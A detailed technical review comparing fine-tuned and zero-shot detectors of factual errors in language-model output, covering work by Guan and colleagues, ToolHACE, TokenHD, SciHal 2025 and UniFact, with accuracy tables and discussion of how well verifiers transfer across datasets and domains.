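FiD had fewer training claims on these sets, with 8,723 for BoolQ-FV and 10,419 for FM2, each about a tenth as many as for FEVER. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023), a study of the data behind FLAN-T5, reports a similar pattern. Without further training, FLAN-T5 sometimes beat a T5 model fine-tuned for the target task, usually when the task had little labelled data.

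FLAN-T5 may also have had an advantage on BoolQ-FV that Guan and colleagues do not discuss. They made sure that its training data did not include BoolQ-FV, but Longpre and colleagues list BoolQ, the source of the questions, among those data. Thorne and colleagues also redivided the BoolQ questions into new training and test sets, so FLAN-T5 had probably trained on some of the test claims in question form, with their answers. This probably does not fully explain its lead, since FiD started from a smaller FLAN-T5 with the same training. The large model was also right about only 56 per cent of BoolQ-FV claims without passages, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It also led on FM2, which was not in its training data.

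A large fine-tuned model did not necessarily do better than FiD. Guan and colleagues also tested an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on six datasets, including FEVER, to judge whether one text follows from another. Its accuracy was 81.7 per cent on FEVER, 54.8 per cent on BoolQ-FV and 65.5 per cent on FM2. The model was trained on gold evidence but tested with ten retrieved passages, many of them irrelevant. Changing the evidence can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, even on a dataset used in training.

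The zero-shot verifiers had weak spots too. Guan and colleagues tested FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT on four specialised datasets with gold evidence:

| Dataset | FLAN-T5 11B | ChatGPT | Most common label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 78.4 (84.6) | 79.6 (76.7) | 62.0 |
| XSumFaith (news summaries) | 78.2 (70.8) | 76.4 (68.1) | 93.0 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 92.4 (93.2) | 92.5 (71.0) | 90.1 |
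| SciFact (science) | 83.2 (95.3) | 88.0 (86.4) | 52.9 |

On XSumFaith, both were less accurate than a program that flags every summary, and their AUROCs were also low. On SciFact, ChatGPT was more accurate than FLAN-T5, even though FLAN-T5 had been trained on that dataset.

### Transfer between datasets

Guan and colleagues tested each copy of FiD on the other datasets to see how well fine-tuning transfers, and added a fourth copy trained on SciFact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

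| Trained on | Tested on FEVER | BoolQ-FV | FM2 | SciFact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FEVER | 94.6 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| BoolQ-FV | 83.1 | 82.7 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| FM2 | 89.4 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 70.2 |
| SciFact | 65.8 | 71.9 | 52.6 | 78.5 |
| Most common label | 51.7 | 70.6 | 50.7 | 52.9 |

The copy trained on FEVER has a generalisation gap of 17 points on BoolQ-FV, 25 on FM2 and 19 on SciFact. Guan and colleagues conclude that supervised verifiers generalise poorly. However, these gaps also reflect the difficulty of the test sets. The copy trained on FM2 scores only 77.0 per cent on FM2, which is 17.6 points below the in-domain score on FEVER. Only the remaining 7.0 points of the 24.6-point drop from FEVER to FM2 can be attributed to training on a different dataset. The same calculation gives a loss of 5.1 points for BoolQ-FV and 2.6 for SciFact, or five of SciFact's 191 test claims.

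The large FLAN-T5 beat the in-domain copies of FiD on both BoolQ-FV and FM2, so their scores are not an upper limit. The copy trained on FEVER scored about 8 points below that FLAN-T5 model on BoolQ-FV and 12 below it on FM2. FiD's scores on BoolQ-FV and SciFact may also be inflated, since its starting model had already trained on BoolQ and SciFact.

Transfer from FM2 to FEVER works better than transfer from FEVER to FM2. The copy trained on FM2 reaches 89.4 per cent on FEVER, only 5.2 points below the copy trained on FEVER, despite training on a tenth as many claims. To allow for the difficulty of the test sets, each copy can be compared with a baseline that always gives the most common label. The copy trained on FM2 achieves 88 per cent of the improvement over this baseline that in-domain training brings on FEVER, while the copy trained on FEVER achieves 74 per cent of the corresponding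 improvement on FM2.

The shortcuts in FEVER's wording may explain the difference. Eisenschlos and colleagues trained a classifier to label claims without seeing any evidence. It correctly labelled 79.1 per cent of FEVER claims but only 61.9 per cent of FM2 claims. Word pairs such as "did not", "is only" and "incapable of" were among the best clues that a FEVER claim was refuted, and FM2 had few such clues. A second classifier that saw the evidence was 79.3 per cent accurate on the FEVER claims that the first got wrong, while its FM2 counterpart was 78.1 per cent accurate on all of FM2. FM2 is therefore about as hard as the hard part of FEVER, and a verifier trained on it gains less from learning shortcuts.

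Harder training claims did not help on every dataset. On both BoolQ-FV and SciFact, the copy trained on FEVER did better than the copy trained on FM2. The amount of training data and the style of the claims may both matter here.

Thorne and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry between BoolQ-FV and FEVER on the related task of picking out the sentences that settle a claim. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa, trained on FEVER, had an F1 of 75.4 per cent there but only 19.8 per cent on BoolQ-FV, where it found just 3.6 per cent of the refuting sentences. A model trained on BoolQ-FV scored 49.0 per cent on the BoolQ-FV test set and 54.8 per cent on FEVER. The drop from FEVER to BoolQ-FV is much larger than FiD's, probably because picking sentences from every section of an article is harder than giving one verdict on retrieved passages.

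### Text written by language models

People wrote the claims in FEVER, BoolQ-FV and FM2, so Guan and colleagues collected text from four generators (the large FLAN-T5, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, and GPT-3.5) to compare FiD with the zero-shot verifiers on model output. In one task, the generator received the first two tokens of a FEVER claim and completed the sentence. In the other, it wrote five sentences about a subject from Wikipedia. Each task had 50 inputs. At least three annotators searched Wikipedia and labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped sentences that any annotator found subjective or hard to understand. This left 193 completed sentences and 568 sentences from paragraphs, with Fleiss kappas of 0.91 and 0.74 respectively.

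FiD's results in the next table come from the version trained on FEVER. All figures are percentages, and "factual" is the positive class. The accuracies are calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of sentences in each class.

| Text | Verifier | Precision | Recall | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed sentences | FiD | 79.0 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 11.0 | 80 |
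| | FLAN-T5 11B | 96.5 | 84.5 | 93.1 | 10.5 | 88 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 17.7 | 82 |
| | ChatGPT | 91.7 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 15.0 | 85 |
| Paragraph sentences | FiD | 35.9 | 92.9 | 85.9 | 38.9 | 53 |
| | FLAN-T5 11B | 76.0 | 71.6 | 88.0 | 9.2 | 86 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 38.5 | 95.5 | 87.7 | 41.4 | 57 |
| | ChatGPT | 51.7 | 90.3 | 79.7 | 25.6 | 74 |

FiD's accuracy falls from 94.6 per cent on FEVER to 80 per cent on completed sentences and 53 per cent on paragraph sentences. Flagging every paragraph sentence as a hallucination would be 73 per cent accurate. FLAN-T5's accuracy also falls, but only to 88 per cent on completed sentences and 86 per cent on paragraph sentences.

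FiD still ranks the paragraph sentences almost as well as FLAN-T5 does, with an AUROC of 85.9 per cent compared with 88.0. In a sample of this size, that difference could be due to chance. FiD's main problem is that its scores are too high. It passed about 71 per cent of the sentences when only 27 per cent were factual, so most of those it passed were non-factual. The base-rate correction described earlier would raise the threshold, which would probably help a lot. Guan and colleagues did not try this, but they do report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. FiD scores 76.7 per cent, behind FLAN-T5 at 80.9 but ahead of GPT-3.5 at 70.6.

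GPT-3.5 tended to answer "yes". It was nearly as lenient as FiD, and its ECE was slightly worse. ChatGPT accepted about 48 per cent of the paragraph sentences. In one example, the evidence said that Pope Gregory XIII had studied mathematics and taught law, but ChatGPT accepted the false claim that he had taught mathematics before becoming pope. FLAN-T5 rejected the claim. Leniency on new text is therefore not specific to fine-tuned verifiers.

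How a detector divides the text also matters. When FLAN-T5 scored whole paragraphs directly, its scores correlated at 45.1 with the share of factual sentences, where 100 is a perfect correlation. When it scored each sentence separately and the researchers averaged the scores, the correlation rose to 79.4. Splitting the text further, into single facts, brought no clear gain. FActScore, which uses a language model to do this, reached 79.7 with FLAN-T5 as the judge, but its AUROC on individual sentences was lower than that of FLAN-T5 alone (84.0 against 88.0 per cent). Guan and colleagues suggest that the splitting step introduces errors.

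### Fine-tuning or size

FiD and the larger FLAN-T5 differ in both size and training. Comparing FiD with the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, the model it was fine-tuned from, removes the difference in size. The table gives correlations with the human labels on the same scale. FiD's score on FM2 comes from the copy trained on FM2, and its other scores from the copy trained on FEVER.

| Verifier | FEVER | FM2 | Completed sentences | Paragraph sentences |
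|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FiD, 780M | 90.5 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 46.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 780M, zero-shot | 85.8 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 55.6 |
| FLAN-T5, 3B, zero-shot | 88.6 | 66.6 | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B, zero-shot | 90.2 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 66.8 |

On FEVER, FiD scores 4.7 points higher than its starting model, about the same gain as using a zero-shot model fourteen times larger. On model-written text, it scores lower than its starting model, by 11.2 points on completed sentences and 9.1 on paragraph sentences. Model size makes almost no difference on completed sentences, so it cannot explain FiD's deficit there. On paragraph sentences, FiD scores 20.3 points lower than the largest FLAN-T5. Slightly less than half of that gap remains when the models are the same size, and most of the benefit of a larger model comes from the increase from 780 million to 3 billion parameters.

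This comparison is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning on FEVER makes a verifier worse on other text, but it has two weaknesses. First, FiD encodes each passage separately, while the zero-shot model reads them all in one prompt, so the models differ in design as well as training. This might help explain why FiD is slightly behind its starting model on FM2 even after training on that dataset. Second, the correlation penalises scores that are too high, even if the ranking is good. GPT-3.5 and the large FLAN-T5 have nearly equal AUROCs on paragraph sentences, but their correlations are 39.5 and 66.8. Guan and colleagues give no AUROC for the small zero-shot model, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning harmed the ranking or only made the scores too high.

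FLAN-T5's success also depends on its earlier training. Guan and colleagues tried two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA and Alpaca, which is LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. With retrieved passages, they were 51.6 and 51.3 per cent accurate on FEVER, no better than always answering "factual". FLAN-T5's much broader training included the datasets ANLI and RTE, according to Longpre and colleagues. Both test whether one text follows from another, which is close to what a verifier does. The comparison is therefore between training on many related tasks and further training on just one.

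### Other possible explanations

FiD was at a disadvantage on paragraph sentences because the zero-shot verifiers saw the preceding sentences and FiD, which had never trained with context, did not. Guan and colleagues estimated the effect of context by removing it from the large FLAN-T5's input. The model's AUROC fell from 87.4 to 81.0 per cent on sentences that referred back to something earlier, but rose from 88.6 to 90.2 per cent on sentences that made sense alone. FiD's overall AUROC of 85.9 per cent lies between the two figures without context, so FiD might rank sentences as well as FLAN-T5 under the same conditions. But context cannot explain why FiD's precision was 17.5 points lower on completed sentences, where no verifier had context.

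Rewriting each sentence first can remove a detector's need for context. When ChatGPT replaced words such as "he" with the names they stood for, FLAN-T5's AUROC on sentences that referred back to earlier text rose to 88.9 per cent, higher than with the original context. The researchers checked twenty of the rewritten sentences and found no mistakes. They did not test FiD on the rewritten sentences, though it would probably benefit.

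Errors in the context can also mislead a verifier. FLAN-T5 had an AUROC of 91.6 per cent on sentences whose context was entirely factual or empty, but 84.1 per cent on those that followed at least one non-factual sentence. Rewriting raised the lower figure only to 85.8 per cent.

FiD's leniency might also come from sentences without evidence, which its training data lacked. They make up 166 of the 413 non-factual sentences in the paragraphs. Leaving them out of the test would raise FiD's precision from 35.9 to at most 61 per cent, the figure if FiD had passed every one of them. FLAN-T5 reached 76.0 per cent with them included. This gap in the training data may therefore account for much of FiD's leniency, but FiD also passed more than a third of the sentences that Wikipedia contradicts.

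The samples of model text are small, and their sentences are not independent, because all four generators worked from the same 50 inputs per task and the sentences of one paragraph share a subject. The 4.5-point difference in AUROC between FLAN-T5 and FiD on completed sentences could be due to chance. The 40-point difference in precision on paragraph sentences is much too large for that. The transfer table gives only one figure for each pair of datasets and does not show how much the results would vary between training runs of FiD.

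### Sensitivity to the prompt

The zero-shot scores in these tables come from one of the four prompts that Guan and colleagues tried. The large FLAN-T5 scores well above FiD with all four, but for GPT-3.5 the choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. On paragraph sentences, GPT-3.5 with the main prompt had a lower correlation with the human labels than FiD, but with five labelled examples added, its average correlation was higher than FiD's.

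On completed sentences, the standard deviation across the four prompts was 0.8 for FLAN-T5, 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and 4.8 for ChatGPT. Giving ChatGPT five examples reduced its standard deviation to 1.3 but raised its average only from 69.6 to 70.2.

ChatGPT was more accurate when asked for a direct verdict than when asked to reason first or give a rating from 1 to 5. Reasoning first lowered its accuracy from 92.8 to 87.5 per cent on FEVER and from 79.1 to 70.7 per cent on FM2. It rejected many more true claims, and its recall on FM2 fell from 75.2 to 51.1 per cent. Guan and colleagues blame errors in the reasoning it wrote. This drop may not occur in current models, which developers train to reason before they answer. Asking for a rating gave accuracies of 89.6 per cent on FEVER and 76.1 per cent on FM2.

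Guan and colleagues may overstate GPT-3.5's sensitivity to prompts because they score it by the probabilities of a fixed list of words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and found that much of the variation between prompts came from scoring answers by their probabilities or requiring exact wording. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers.

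Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording, however. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, could spot invented citations. Each model judged 81 invented and 69 valid citations under four versions of the prompt. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts, but one change of wording could move a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A developer can therefore use such a test to choose a model, but has to measure false alarms again with the exact prompt the detector will use.

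### Statements that are harder to judge

Guan and colleagues also tested how the subject of a statement affects zero-shot verifiers. They used FaVIQ, a set of claims made from questions and answers, because it identifies the part of each claim that may be wrong. For each type of answer, they drew 100 factual and 100 non-factual claims. The verifiers did best when the answer was a person, a building or a work of art, and poorly when it was a number. In particular, they tended to reject true statements about quantities. This was partly because retrieval found less of the evidence for quantities (a recall of 0.43) than for people (0.58). The verifiers also made arithmetic mistakes even when they had the right passage. For example, both FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT accepted an FM2 claim that the composer Georges Bizet died in his early forties, although the dates in the passage showed that he died at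 36.

FLAN-T5's scores also agreed less well with the human labels on text from the larger LLaMA model and GPT-3.5 than on text from the weaker generators, while ChatGPT's agreement was more stable. Guan and colleagues suggest that larger models write fluent statements in which the people and organisations belong together but the stated relation between them is wrong, as in the sentence about the Institute for Employment Studies. FLAN-T5 also gave slightly higher scores to statements it found more predictable, whether or not they were true, which would raise its scores for fluent errors.

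The completed sentences are weak evidence for this effect. GPT-3.5 wrote 49 of them and only five were non-factual, so one or two verdicts could change the correlation considerably. A correlation also tends to be lower when nearly all the statements belong to one class, even if the verifier is equally good at telling the classes apart. The paragraphs provide a better test, since 37 per cent of the 139 sentences GPT-3.5 wrote in them were factual.

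*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar effect with newer models on a different task, judging solutions to problems. Verifiers caught fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Verifiers still accepted almost all the correct solutions from strong generators, so they mainly got worse at catching errors.

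## Tests with other detectors, in other domains and on live model output

Guan and colleagues compared one fine-tuned design, Fusion-in-Decoder, with zero-shot models from 2022 and early 2023. Studies of other detectors and other kinds of text confirm that a fine-tuned verifier is usually less accurate on data unlike its training data, but not that a prompted model always does better on such data. When the training and test data match, the fine-tuned verifier is often much more accurate than the prompted model.

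### FEVER-trained systems on science, health and multi-page claims

*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) compared two FEVER-trained systems with a prompted Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. Three of the four English test sets, Climate-FEVER, SciFact and PubHealth, contain real-world claims about climate, science and health respectively. The fourth, Hover, contains artificial claims that need several pieces of evidence. All these models are now several generations old.

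The FEVER-trained systems, ProoFVer and QA-NatVer, use natural logic, which builds a verdict from the relations between short phrases in the claim and the evidence. For the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, such a system pairs "was published before" with the two dates in the evidence, 1837 and 1836. It then labels the relation, for example as equivalence, entailment or negation. A fixed set of rules turns the sequence of relations into *Supported*, *Refuted* or *Not enough info*. ProoFVer was trained on 145,000 FEVER examples and QA-NatVer on only 64.

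The researchers used Llama in two ways. First, they gave it the claim and the evidence in a plain prompt and asked for a verdict. Second, they used their own method, Zero-NatVer, to have it carry out the natural-logic steps without training on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Verifier | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth | Hover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProoFVer, FEVER-trained | 43.4 | 49.2 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
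| QA-NatVer, FEVER-trained | 47.4 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 58.6 | 57.0 | 78.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Zero-NatVer | 51.1 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 60.3 |

The plain prompt clearly beat both FEVER-trained systems on climate and health claims, tied with QA-NatVer on SciFact, and lost to it by 6.5 points on Hover, the set most like FEVER. QA-NatVer also did better in Danish, scoring 68.4 per cent on DanFEVER, which is modelled on FEVER, against 61.7 for the plain prompt. FEVER training therefore seems to carry over to similar artificial claims but much less to claims that people make in public.

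The systems use different underlying models, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference between them comes from training. QA-NatVer was trained on a tiny fraction of ProoFVer's data and still beat it on all four sets, probably because it started from FLAN-T5, while ProoFVer started from BART, an older model without instruction tuning. When Strong and colleagues ran QA-NatVer's FLAN-T5 without the FEVER examples, its accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on every set. But Guan and colleagues found that training on FEVER made Fusion-in-Decoder worse on model-written text than the FLAN-T5 model it started from. The results probably differ because FLAN-T5 could already answer yes-or-no questions about evidence but had not learned to label natural-logic relations, so even a few examples of that task helped.

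The prompted results also depend heavily on the procedure. On CHEF, a set of Chinese claims, the plain prompt reached 24.0 per cent accuracy and Zero-NatVer reached 53.2 per cent with the same model. Zero-NatVer asks ten differently worded questions about each relation and averages the answers. When it asked one randomly chosen question per relation, its macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Asking four questions cut that by more than half.

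Models trained on the target dataset were better still. For these models, Strong and colleagues found best published accuracies of 86.9 per cent on PubHealth and 81.2 per cent on Hover. Llama's scores may also be too high, because its 15 trillion tokens of training text probably included some of the test sets.

A verifier can also generalise badly because of its training examples rather than fine-tuning itself. To address this, Lu and Liu (2024), in *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*, changed the examples they used to fine-tune Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) for FEVEROUS and Hover, two sets of difficult Wikipedia claims. In some examples they swapped an entity so that the claim and evidence no longer agreed but the wording stayed almost the same. A model cannot label such pairs correctly from wording alone. They also had the model write one explanation for the correct label and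 one for the wrong label, and trained it to prefer the first. They report that the resulting model generalises well and is about as accurate as a conventionally fine-tuned one, or more accurate.

### Answers based on tools

Language models often base their answers on the output of tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of such answers, with 37,135 training examples and 11,606 test examples. Each answer should be faithful to the tool's output. An answer can fail by contradicting that output, adding unsupported content, leaving out something the user asked for, or offering an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a restaurant when the only tool reports the weather.

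The researchers made many of the errors on purpose. For example, they deleted a field from the tool's output so that the original answer mentioned a value with no source, or replaced numbers there so that the answer contradicted them. They also collected natural errors from four open models. Human annotators checked 500 examples and agreed with 90 to 97 per cent of the labels, depending on the category.

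The next table compares three kinds of detector: prompted models, small models fine-tuned on other hallucination data, and small models fine-tuned on ToolHACE. The "response" column is the average F1 over correct answers and three types of error, excluding omissions. The "span" column is the F1 for marking the erroneous words. A marked passage counts only if it closely overlaps the actual error.

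| Detector | Training data | Response | Span |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | none (zero-shot) | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none (zero-shot) | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | none (zero-shot) | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | HAD | 65.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Glaive | 56.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | PsiloQA | 55.7 | 44.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth | 60.3 | 44.2 |
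| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 93.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 95.4 | 79.0 |

Every detector trained on other data was well behind the prompted models at finding the erroneous words, which supports Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that such detectors transfer poorly. But when the detector only had to judge the response, Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, scored 7 points above GPT-4o after training on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions of tables that models wrote from supplied documents. RAGTruth's task is close to ToolHACE's, since in both the detector compares a text with the material it should be based on.

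The transferred model fell behind GPT-4o on types of error missing from its training data. It beat GPT-4o on correct answers, contradictions and unsupported additions, but scored slightly lower on offers of impossible actions (56.7 against 59.4), which have no counterpart in RAGTruth. On omissions, which the averages leave out, its F1 was 12.7 and GPT-4o's was 57.2. A fine-tuned detector needs examples of a new type of error, whereas a zero-shot model can be given a definition in its prompt.

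Training on a subject similar to that of the test set was not enough for good transfer. The Glaive training set consists of dialogues with tools, which the researchers altered in much the same way as ToolHACE, but it produced one of the weaker response-level detectors. The detector may have learned to flag too much, because hallucinated answers make up 86 per cent of the Glaive examples but only 55 per cent of the ToolHACE test set.

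In-domain training raised the response score above 93 for both small models, nearly 30 points higher than any prompted model. Some of this lead may come from traces of how the researchers made the errors. Originally, 99 per cent of the impossible offers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", and the length of an answer revealed two other error types. The researchers corrected both problems, but subtler traces could remain. ModernBERT's results are consistent with this, because it classified responses almost perfectly but was no better than GPT-4o at locating the incorrect words.

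The prompt may also have lowered the general models' scores. It placed invented facts in the same category as impossible offers, while the dataset's definitions count unsupported additions separately. Some of the models' apparent mistakes could therefore be errors they found but categorised differently from the dataset. With labelled examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o's response score fell by about 1 point and GPT-5.4-mini's by 9.

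### From mathematics to code

A detector of reasoning errors shows the same dependence on training data. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors called TokenHD, which give every token of a solution a probability of being wrong. The detectors read only the question and the solution, without retrieved evidence, so they check reasoning and do not look up facts. The training set had about 49,000 GPT-4o-mini solutions to mathematical problems. Four other language models marked the errors, and the researchers weighted each model's judgements by how well they agreed with those of stronger models.

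The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 64.6 on the tokens of faulty solutions to problems from Math-500, a standard mathematics test set. Before it was trained as a detector, the same model scored 49.5 when prompted to find the errors. GPT-4.1 scored 46.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini 71.4. The detector also outperformed GPT-4.1 on science and finance questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

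Computer code was a bigger change of domain. The table gives the same F1 measure for the detector trained on mathematics and for a version also trained on code and on solutions by a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. CodeElo and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming problems.

| Solutions written by | Detector's training data | Math-500 | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
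| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics and code | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | mathematics | 41.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | mathematics and code | 42.5 | 68.2 | 56.8 |

On GPT-4o-mini's solutions, the first detector scored 15 points lower on CodeElo than on Math-500. That gap understates the effect of the unfamiliar domain, because errors in code were easier to find once the detector had trained on them. The first detector scored 24 points below the code-trained version on CodeElo and 29 points below it on LiveCodeBench.

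The first detector's F1 on Math-500 was 23 points lower for Gemini's solutions than for GPT-4o-mini's, probably because Gemini's mathematical errors are harder to locate or to label consistently. A failure to generalise to a new generator is a less likely cause, because the second detector had trained on mathematical solutions by Gemini and gained only 1 point.

On unfamiliar code, the detector mostly missed errors and rarely raised false alarms. In correct CodeElo solutions by GPT-4o-mini, it left about 99 per cent of tokens unflagged, compared with 95 per cent after training on code. Checking only for false alarms would therefore not have revealed the missed errors. Min and colleagues give no results for prompted models on code, so their study does not show whether prompting would have worked better.

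The researchers also tried a remedy that required fewer resources. They trained one detector for mathematics and another for code, then merged their weights. The merged detectors scored 63 to 68 on GPT-4o-mini's code but at most 50.5 on its mathematics. Training a single detector on both kinds of data required more resources but avoided this drop.

### When fine-tuning learns the annotators' habits

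In the SciHal 2025 competition, teams classified claims from an AI research assistant's answers as *entailed*, *contradicted* or *unverifiable*, based on the scientific abstracts the assistant cited. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came first of nine on this task. It takes a majority vote of three fine-tuned encoders, small models that classify text rather than generate it. Its weighted F1 was 0.60 on the 500 claims used for the public ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, reached 0.49 with a zero-shot prompt, and GPT-4o reached 0.43 with a majority vote over ten answers.

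The way the organisers chose the test claims probably favoured fine-tuning. The test set contains only claims that experts and the organisers' language-model detector had labelled differently. Further experts then settled the labels. A prompted model that makes the same mistakes as that detector would do worse on these claims than on ordinary ones.

Most of the DeBERTa encoder's advantage over zero-shot DeepSeek-R1 came from training on examples that matched the test. DeBERTa scored 0.57 when it trained on disputed claims like those in the test, but 0.50, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, when it trained on claims where the experts and the detector had agreed. Before that, it had trained on 885,242 pairs of texts, including pairs derived from FEVER, to judge whether one text follows from the other.

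Those examples reflected the annotators' habits as well as their knowledge. Schopf and colleagues found nearly identical cases with different labels, especially where a claim contained something absent from the abstract, which annotators sometimes labelled a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable. The prompted models followed the written definitions and chose "unverifiable". They were also stricter about claims that the abstract supported only indirectly. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to check each part of a claim separately made it stricter still and lowered its score to 0.44.

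Some of these differences would not matter to a detector that only passes or flags claims, because it would flag a claim under either negative label. The treatment of indirect support does matter, because it decides whether a claim passes. A fine-tuned verifier can learn an organisation's own standard from examples, even if that standard is unwritten, but it will also learn the inconsistencies in them. The winning score is also slightly inflated, because the team picked the three encoders by their results on the public ranking.

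### Two verifiers on the same live answers

The studies described so far rely on fixed sets of text. Su and colleagues instead had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, answer questions and then ran many detectors on the answers. Their framework, UniFact, uses six test sets of 500 questions each. Three of them, PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, test knowledge of single facts. A fourth uses the "bridge" questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, which require the model to connect facts. The other two use questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA that require it to compare two things.

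The fine-tuned verifier was a small BERT model, and the zero-shot verifier was Qwen2.5 32B, prompted to rate each answer from 0 (completely reliable) to 1 (completely unreliable). Both received the top three Wikipedia passages from a BM25 search. BERT was fine-tuned only on answers generated by UniFact, not on FEVER or any other outside dataset. Its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, though for different questions. The comparison is therefore between an in-domain verifier and a prompted model, and does not test transfer. Su and colleagues do not say whether they trained one BERT for everything or a separate one for each test set and answering model.

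The table gives AUROC when the search used both the question and the answer.

| Test set | BERT, Llama's answers | Prompt, Llama's answers | BERT, Qwen's answers | Prompt, Qwen's answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2Wiki, bridge | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2Wiki, comparison | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
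| PopQA | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

BERT ranked the answers better in seven of the twelve cases, the prompted model did in four, and they tied in one. The gap between them varied most on Llama's answers, where BERT led by 0.33 on PopQA and trailed by 0.14 on Natural Questions. In-domain training thus gave no consistent advantage here, even over a prompt that performed at chance level in some cases.

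BERT may score high on PopQA by recognizing the kinds of question Llama tends to get wrong, rather than by checking evidence. PopQA's questions come from a small number of templates, so a classifier could learn such patterns. BERT did slightly better on this set (0.83) when the search ignored the answer, which fits that explanation. Testing BERT without the passages would show whether it is right, but Su and colleagues do not report such a test. If BERT does rely on these patterns, it would have to learn them again for each new generator.

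The prompted model probably scored low on PopQA because it was prompted to treat any information missing from the passages as a hallucination. When the search finds nothing relevant, the model should rate true and false answers equally badly, which makes its ranking useless. The same model, Qwen2.5 32B, can recognise wrong answers when it has the right material. It also produced the test labels, using the correct answer and supporting passages, and human checkers agreed with 97.4 per cent of its "hallucination" labels and 99.0 per cent of the others.

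### Adding signals from inside the model

UniFact also includes thirteen methods that, unlike the verifiers compared here, use signals from the answering model and no retrieved evidence. Some use only the model's uncertainty, such as length-normalised predictive entropy (LNPE), which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible words, adjusted for the length of the answer. Others generate several answers and check whether they agree. A few, such as SAPLMA and MIND, train a classifier on the model's internal activations.

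The trained classifiers did not perform consistently well across answering models. MIND's AUROC on PopQA was 0.80 for Llama's answers but 0.56 for Qwen's. SAPLMA averaged only 0.58 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen over the six sets. LNPE, which needs no training, averaged 0.72 for Llama and 0.66 for Qwen, the same as BERT to two decimal places.

Su and colleagues counted which kind of method scored highest on each set. For Llama's answers, a method using internal signals won on four sets and an evidence-based verifier on two. For Qwen's answers, each kind won on half the sets. This count favours the internal methods because there were thirteen of them and only four verifiers, so they had more chances to win.

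Their measure of whether the two kinds of method make different mistakes is more useful. For pairs of methods, they calculated how often exactly one was right, how much accuracy a perfect choice between them would add to the better one, and how often one was right when the other was wrong.

| Pairs of methods | Exactly one right | Possible gain | Right when the other is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
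| Both use internal signals | 31.5% | 11.8 points | 50.3% |
| Both use retrieved evidence | 37.9% | 10.2 points | 49.6% |
| One of each | 42.8% | 14.4 points | 63.4% |

If two methods made their mistakes independently, each would be right about the other's errors as often as it is right in general. The figure of 63.4 per cent in the last column could therefore mean that mixed pairs have nearly independent errors, without either method being especially good where the other fails. The pairs in which both methods use evidence include near-duplicates, such as the same BERT design with two search queries, which tend to make the same errors.

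Two examples show why the errors differ. A prompted verifier accepted an answer that named the wrong composers for the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* when the search found nothing about the theme, but rejected it when given a relevant passage. An internal method flagged a correct answer that the band Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, because the model could have phrased its long explanation in many ways and so appeared uncertain.

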